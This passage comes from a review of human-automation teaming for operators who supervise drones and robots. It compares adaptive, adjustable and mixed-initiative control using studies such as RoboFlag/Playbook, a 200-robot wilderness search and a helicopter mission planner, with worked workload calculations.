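| The system | After 30 seconds with two unanswered alerts, the system gives the waiting drones to the planner. The operator finishes drawing, spends 10 seconds working out why two routes have appeared, and checks them | 110 s |
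| Either | After 30 seconds, the system offers to plan for the waiting drones. The operator takes 3 seconds to accept, finishes drawing and checks the two routes | 103 s |

With these invented numbers, it hardly matters who changes the mode, as long as it changes. The arrangements differ more in how likely the mode is to change when it should. If the operator notices the overload half the time, the system detects it 70% of the time, and their misses are independent, at least one of them catches it 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 85% of the time.

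That is a good argument for mixed initiative, but it weakens if operators stop monitoring their workload because the system does it for them. If they then noticed only 10% of overloads, the chance that an overload is detected by either the operator or the system would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.3 = 73%, barely better than the 70% for the system alone.

### Calling plays in RoboFlag

Letting the operator choose the mode is of little use if switching takes as much time as it saves. One solution comes from team sports, where a captain calls a play and the players work out their own movements. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, argue for giving operators this kind of control, which they call delegation. The operator and the software need a shared model of the tasks, from large ones down to their component steps, so that the operator can hand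 over work at any level.

*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) tested a simple version of a delegation interface, called Playbook. Participants played RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag, with up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. They could send robots to waypoints or call plays, such as patrolling the border, which the robots carried out on their own.

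In the first of three experiments, Playbook led to more successful and shorter missions when participants couldn't predict whether the opponents would attack or defend. In the second, participants performed best when they could use both plays and waypoints as they liked, though they rated their workload slightly higher.

Optional control worked better here than in Li and colleagues' study, perhaps because plays are easier to use well. A play does roughly what its name suggests, whereas Li's participants had to wait to see what the algorithm would do with their durations.

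The third experiment compared eight interfaces, which *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface* (Furukawa, 2005) describes in more detail. Four were restrictive. For example, one allowed only waypoints for one robot at a time, and another allowed only "superplays", which commanded the whole team. The other four let participants choose how many robots a command applied to, and the most flexible also let them choose between waypoints, plays and superplays. Participants performed better with the flexible interfaces when they had four robots, but not when they had eight.

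The researchers suspect that full flexibility took too much effort with eight robots. A small cost per choice could have this effect:

share of time busy = robots × (time to command + time to choose) / time between commands

Suppose each robot needs a command once a minute, giving it takes 6 seconds, and choosing which kind to give takes another 2.

| | Without a choice | With a choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
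| Four robots | 40% | 53% |
| Eight robots | 80% | 107% |

Four robots leave plenty of time for choosing. With eight, the same 2 seconds per command are more than the operator has.

Furukawa tested the explanation with a computer model of the operator, running it 1,000 times for each interface and team size. The simulated workload followed much the same pattern as participants' ratings and was high for the most flexible interface, particularly with eight robots. But Furukawa built the model on the assumption that people take longer to decide when they have more options, so the simulation shows only that extra decision time could explain the result. Furukawa also changed an assumption about two of the interfaces after their simulated workload came out too low, which improved the match.

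Choice wasn't the only source of workload, since participants rated workload higher for interfaces that offered only waypoints than for those with plays. Removing the choice would therefore have reduced workload only if the designers had kept the plays and removed the waypoints, which would have left operators no way to correct a play that didn't suit the situation.

IMPACT, a later system described in *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (2022), keeps the plays but gives the operator fewer details to choose. One person uses it to control air, ground and sea vehicles. If the operator calls for air surveillance of a building, a software agent recommends a vehicle based on travel time, fuel use and other factors. The operator still decides when to hand over the task and how much of it to hand over. Lin and Goodrich's time slider gave students a similar choice for each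 segment of a path.

### Help that switches itself on

An adaptive system needs a trigger. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) lists four basic kinds, which designers can also combine. For a drone operator, these triggers might work as follows.

| Trigger | Example | How it could go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event in the mission | The authorities close some airspace | The designers didn't foresee the event, or the operator is coping well without help |
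| Operator's performance | The operator misses two alerts in a row | Help arrives only after performance has dropped |
| Operator's physical state | The operator's heart rate rises | The operator is excited, not overloaded |
| Model of the operator | The model predicts that three detours at once are too many | This operator is faster or slower than the model |

Their experiment used participants' performance as the trigger. Participants supervised a UAV and a ground vehicle on a reconnaissance mission. They had to identify targets in the UAV's pictures, restart or reroute the ground vehicle whenever it stopped, answer messages, and notice when an icon moved on the map. In one condition, they did all this by hand. In another, software identified the UAV's targets throughout. In the adaptive condition, the same software switched on only if a participant was missing too many of the icon movements.

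Both adaptive and permanent help improved participants' situation awareness and their detection of icon movements, and reduced their workload. Adaptive help improved detection and reduced workload significantly more than permanent help did.

Part-time help was surprisingly better, even though participants with permanent help had it whenever they needed it. Perhaps supervising the software took some work, which the adaptive version spared participants when they were coping. The software recognised targets and didn't plan routes, and an operator can ignore an unexpected label on a target more easily than an unexpected turn by a drone. Rerouting the ground vehicle took only a button press in all conditions. The experiment therefore supports using performance as a trigger, but it can't show how operators react when a planner takes over a route they were about to draw.

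### Two hundred searchers and one supervisor

*On Using Mixed-Initiative Control* (Hardin and Goodrich, 2009) compared all three arrangements in a simulated wilderness search. A supervisor had ten minutes to find five missing people with 200 ground robots. Ten items from each person's backpack lay near that person, and hundreds of irrelevant objects were spread across the map. The robots added whatever they found to a queue, and the supervisor decided which objects to keep.

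In the adaptive version, the searchers chose where to look. When the supervisor confirmed that an object came from a backpack, some of them began a close search around it. The supervisor couldn't direct them in any other way. In the adjustable version, the supervisor drew search areas, assigned searchers to them and set how much they could do on their own. In the mixed-initiative version, the supervisor could also draw areas and assign searchers, but the searchers started close searches on their own and chose a new area whenever they finished one.

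"Adaptive" has a narrower meaning here than in the icon experiment. A confirmed find triggered the change, and the system did not estimate the supervisor's workload or performance.

In the first experiment, with 12 participants, the arrangements didn't differ significantly in how many missing people the supervisors found. For the second, with 18 participants, Hardin and Goodrich slowed the searchers down and halved their chance of spotting an object. These changes made good directions from the supervisor more important, which put the adaptive version at a disadvantage.

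| Second experiment | Adaptive | Adjustable | Mixed initiative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing people found | Fewest | Most (tied) | Most (tied) |
| Ground covered | Almost 90% | Below 55% | 63% |
| Time searchers spent idle | None | 18% | None |
| Simulator steps to classify an object | 163 | 923 | 550 |

Hardin and Goodrich conclude that mixed initiative performed best overall, but it only tied with adjustable control on the number of missing people found. It had the highest "probability of success", at about 57%, but they calculated this from the searchers' paths and an assumed distribution of where the missing people might be. They also appear to have treated each participant's four trials as independent in their statistical tests, so the p-values are probably too low.

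There is better evidence that mixed initiative saved the supervisor work. With adjustable control, searchers stood idle because the supervisor was busy or hadn't noticed that they had finished. The mixed-initiative searchers carried on, and the supervisor had more time for the queue.

This didn't protect supervisors from a heavier load, though. In the first experiment, doubling the number of irrelevant objects raised the classification time from 511 steps to 2,059 under mixed initiative, and from 926 to 1,726 under adjustable control. The difference between these increases wasn't significant, but it doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that mixed initiative was better regardless of workload.

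The search task suits mixed initiative better than UAV path planning does. A searcher that chooses its own area usually does something useful, and if it chooses badly, 199 others are still searching. With four drones, one bad choice affects a quarter of the fleet, and a drone can do real damage by entering closed airspace. The searchers also had no airspace rules, so the experiment tested who should choose areas and roles and provides little evidence about who should draw a path.

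Supervisors often sent searchers a long way to a new area when others were closer. Hardin and Goodrich think this cancelled out some of the benefit of knowing where to look. The same problem may arise for a supervisor with four drones. The supervisor could choose the area and let the software choose the nearest drone, without either of them changing the mode.

### The Munich planner and the helicopter commander

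Strenzke (2019) argues in *Cooperation of Human and Artificial Intelligence on the Planning and Execution* that designers can hardly know in advance which parts of a planning problem will suit the person and which the software, so both should be able to start or change a plan. Strenzke built a planner on this principle at the Bundeswehr University Munich for a helicopter commander who transports troops and directs three UAVs, which fly ahead to check the route and the landing site.

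In *The MMP*, Strenzke and Schulte (2011) explain how the software determines whether to alert the commander. The commander gives each UAV a list of tasks, such as checking a route or landing, and can add to the list during the flight. Two copies of the planner start running whenever the situation or the orders change, or when the commander enters something that conflicts with the current plan.

One copy must keep the commander's tasks and fill in whatever is missing. The resulting plan is the system's estimate of what the commander intends to do. The other copy plans the mission from scratch, without those tasks. Both score each plan on the risk to the crew and the aircraft, any departure from the orders, and the length of the flight.

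| State of the commander's plan | What the software does |
| --- | --- |
| No urgent gaps, and a reasonable cost | Stays silent |
| A UAV lacks a step that its next task requires | The UAV adds the step itself |
| A UAV will soon run out of tasks | Warns the commander, then suggests a task if the commander asks for one |
| The plan costs much more than the one from scratch | Can offer the new plan as a replacement |

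The software continuously completes the commander's partial plan in the background but usually doesn't show the result. In the 2011 version, it offered a whole new plan only in special cases. Strenzke and Schulte intended to add two settings, one for how long the planners should run and one for how much lower the new plan's cost must be. They give 20 seconds and 10,000 cost points as an example. If, after 20 seconds, the completed plan cost 32,000 points and the plan made from scratch cost 20,000, the software would offer the new plan. If the completed plan cost 26,000, it would not.

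How long the assistant waits before comparing the plans matters because the plan made from scratch isn't always better. In one example, the plan built around the commander's tasks had become better than the one made from scratch after 16 seconds. The unrestricted planner could have found the same plan, but it was still searching. An assistant that compared the plans too early might interrupt a commander who had the better idea.

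In this design, the software treats a late or inefficient plan as a sign that the commander needs help, whether the cause is overload, a mistake or a missed message. It doesn't need to measure the commander's stress. However, a commander who deliberately takes a longer corridor for a reason the planner doesn't account for can trigger the same response.

In the first trial, four German Army helicopter pilots each flew two training missions with the assistant, two test missions without it, and then two test missions with it. In questionnaires, they rated its suggestions as rather useful and said the suggestions lowered their workload slightly. The test missions with the assistant always came last, so practice could account for a slight improvement. Strenzke's dissertation reports simulator missions that eight professional German Army aviators carried out with and without the planner. They considered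 its advice more useful than hindering. Strenzke bases the main conclusions on their opinions because eight people are too few for firm statistics. Both trials come from the same project, so they may share some participants.

The pilots' answers are good evidence that professionals can tolerate a planner that interrupts them, but not that it interrupted at the right moments. Researchers could test the timing by randomly delaying or suppressing some of the same planner's suggestions and comparing the cost of the pilots' final plans.

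The system also had faults that could make an interruption unwelcome. The planner sometimes produced routes that were obviously longer than necessary, because it had no geometric planning. It also planned from scratch each time, so a new suggestion could differ from the previous one in many ways. Strenzke and Schulte say such differences were rare, because the copy of the planner that kept the commander's tasks had less room to change the plan. Early in a mission, when the plan had about 75 steps, finding a satisfactory solution took 20 to 30 seconds even on a powerful computer.

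### When a change comes at the wrong time

An unrequested change of mode can confuse the operator even if the change would otherwise have been helpful. In *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload*, Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007) warn that if the system adapts without the user's approval or knowledge, the unpredictability may outweigh the benefit. Their paper presents a design and has no experimental results, but Ruff and Calhoun suspected mode errors in their experiments, and a system that changes its own settings gives operators more chances to make them.

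A small indicator on the screen may not prevent such errors. In Durlach's (2004) study of a military map display, cited by Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, people normally noticed 79% of changes in an icon's position, but only 37% when something else happened on the screen at the same moment, such as a window closing. An adaptive system changes the mode when a lot is happening, so the operator could easily miss the indicator.

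One remedy is for the system to ask the operator before it changes modes. Another is for it to change only what the operator sees and leave the decisions to the operator. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which participants chose which friendly unit should engage which enemy. Some had software that recommended a choice, and others had software that only listed the possible pairings with relevant facts such as distances. When the software was wrong, the recommendations made participants' decisions much less accurate, but the lists didn't. For an overloaded drone operator, the system could highlight the drones whose routes cross closed airspace and sort them by the time left. Doing this when the operator didn't need it would do little harm.

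Workload estimates will sometimes be wrong, and even a fairly good detector can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose an operator is overloaded for 10 minutes of a 100-minute mission. A detector that recognises 80% of the overloaded minutes and raises a false alarm in 10% of the others will trigger 8 times correctly and 9 times wrongly. If each trigger changes the mode automatically and confuses the operator for 10 seconds, the total is 170 seconds. If each trigger instead offers a change that takes 3 seconds to accept or decline, the total is 51 seconds. Offering the change is therefore better when the detector is poor, but only an automatic change will help when the operator is too busy to answer.

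The mode can flip back and forth even when the system measures the operator's workload perfectly. Suppose the planner switches on when the operator is busy more than 70% of the time and off when the figure drops below 70%. An operator who is busy 75% of the time without the planner and 55% with it will get the planner, drop below 70%, lose the planner and rise above 70% again. Setting the switch-off threshold at 50% solves this, because the planner then stays on until the mission itself becomes easier.

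The objection that choosing takes work applies most strongly to adjustable autonomy, and the RoboFlag results with eight robots are consistent with it. A default setting saves most of that work because the operator doesn't have to choose for every command. But the default also influences what operators choose, as the dial's starting position did in OPS-USERS. Designers who offer a choice still decide what happens when the operator doesn't make one.

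### Handing a drone back to the operator

Giving a route to the planner is easier than taking it back, because the software already has the map, position and destination that the planner needs. But an operator who takes over has to find out where the drone is going, why it is going there and what has gone wrong.

Xu and colleagues' pilots needed 38 seconds on average to take over a drone by hand. Suppose a drone is 90 seconds from closed airspace, and its planner searches for 30 seconds before it gives up and alerts the operator. If the takeover then takes 38 seconds, the operator has only 22 seconds to notice the alert and finish other work, which isn't much for someone with several other drones. To allow 40 seconds, the planner would have to alert the operator after 12 seconds, while it was still searching. The operator could start looking at the problem, and the planner could withdraw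 the alert if it found a route.

Some of these early requests would be unnecessary. If the planner finds a route by itself within 30 seconds in 90 of every 100 searches, but takes more than 12 seconds in half of those, then 45 searches will produce a request that the planner later withdraws, and 10 will produce one that the operator has to deal with. A quiet marker next to the drone might be enough at 12 seconds, with a sound only if the planner fails to find a route.

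Recent systems mostly leave the decision to the operator. Xu and colleagues' pilots could change the mode of one drone at a time, which limits the consequences of a bad choice and avoids changing the mode of drones that are doing well. But with 15 drones, several pilots mostly waited for alerts, so the software strongly influenced when they stepped in.

People also seem to want the software to take some initiative. Participants in Jiang and colleagues' tunnel experiment preferred requests from the software, and Andersson and Othman's experiment also found favourable results for such requests. But none of these three 2026 studies compared requests with a system that changed the mode by itself, so they show what operators accept and prefer but not which arrangement gets the most drones safely round a no-fly zone.
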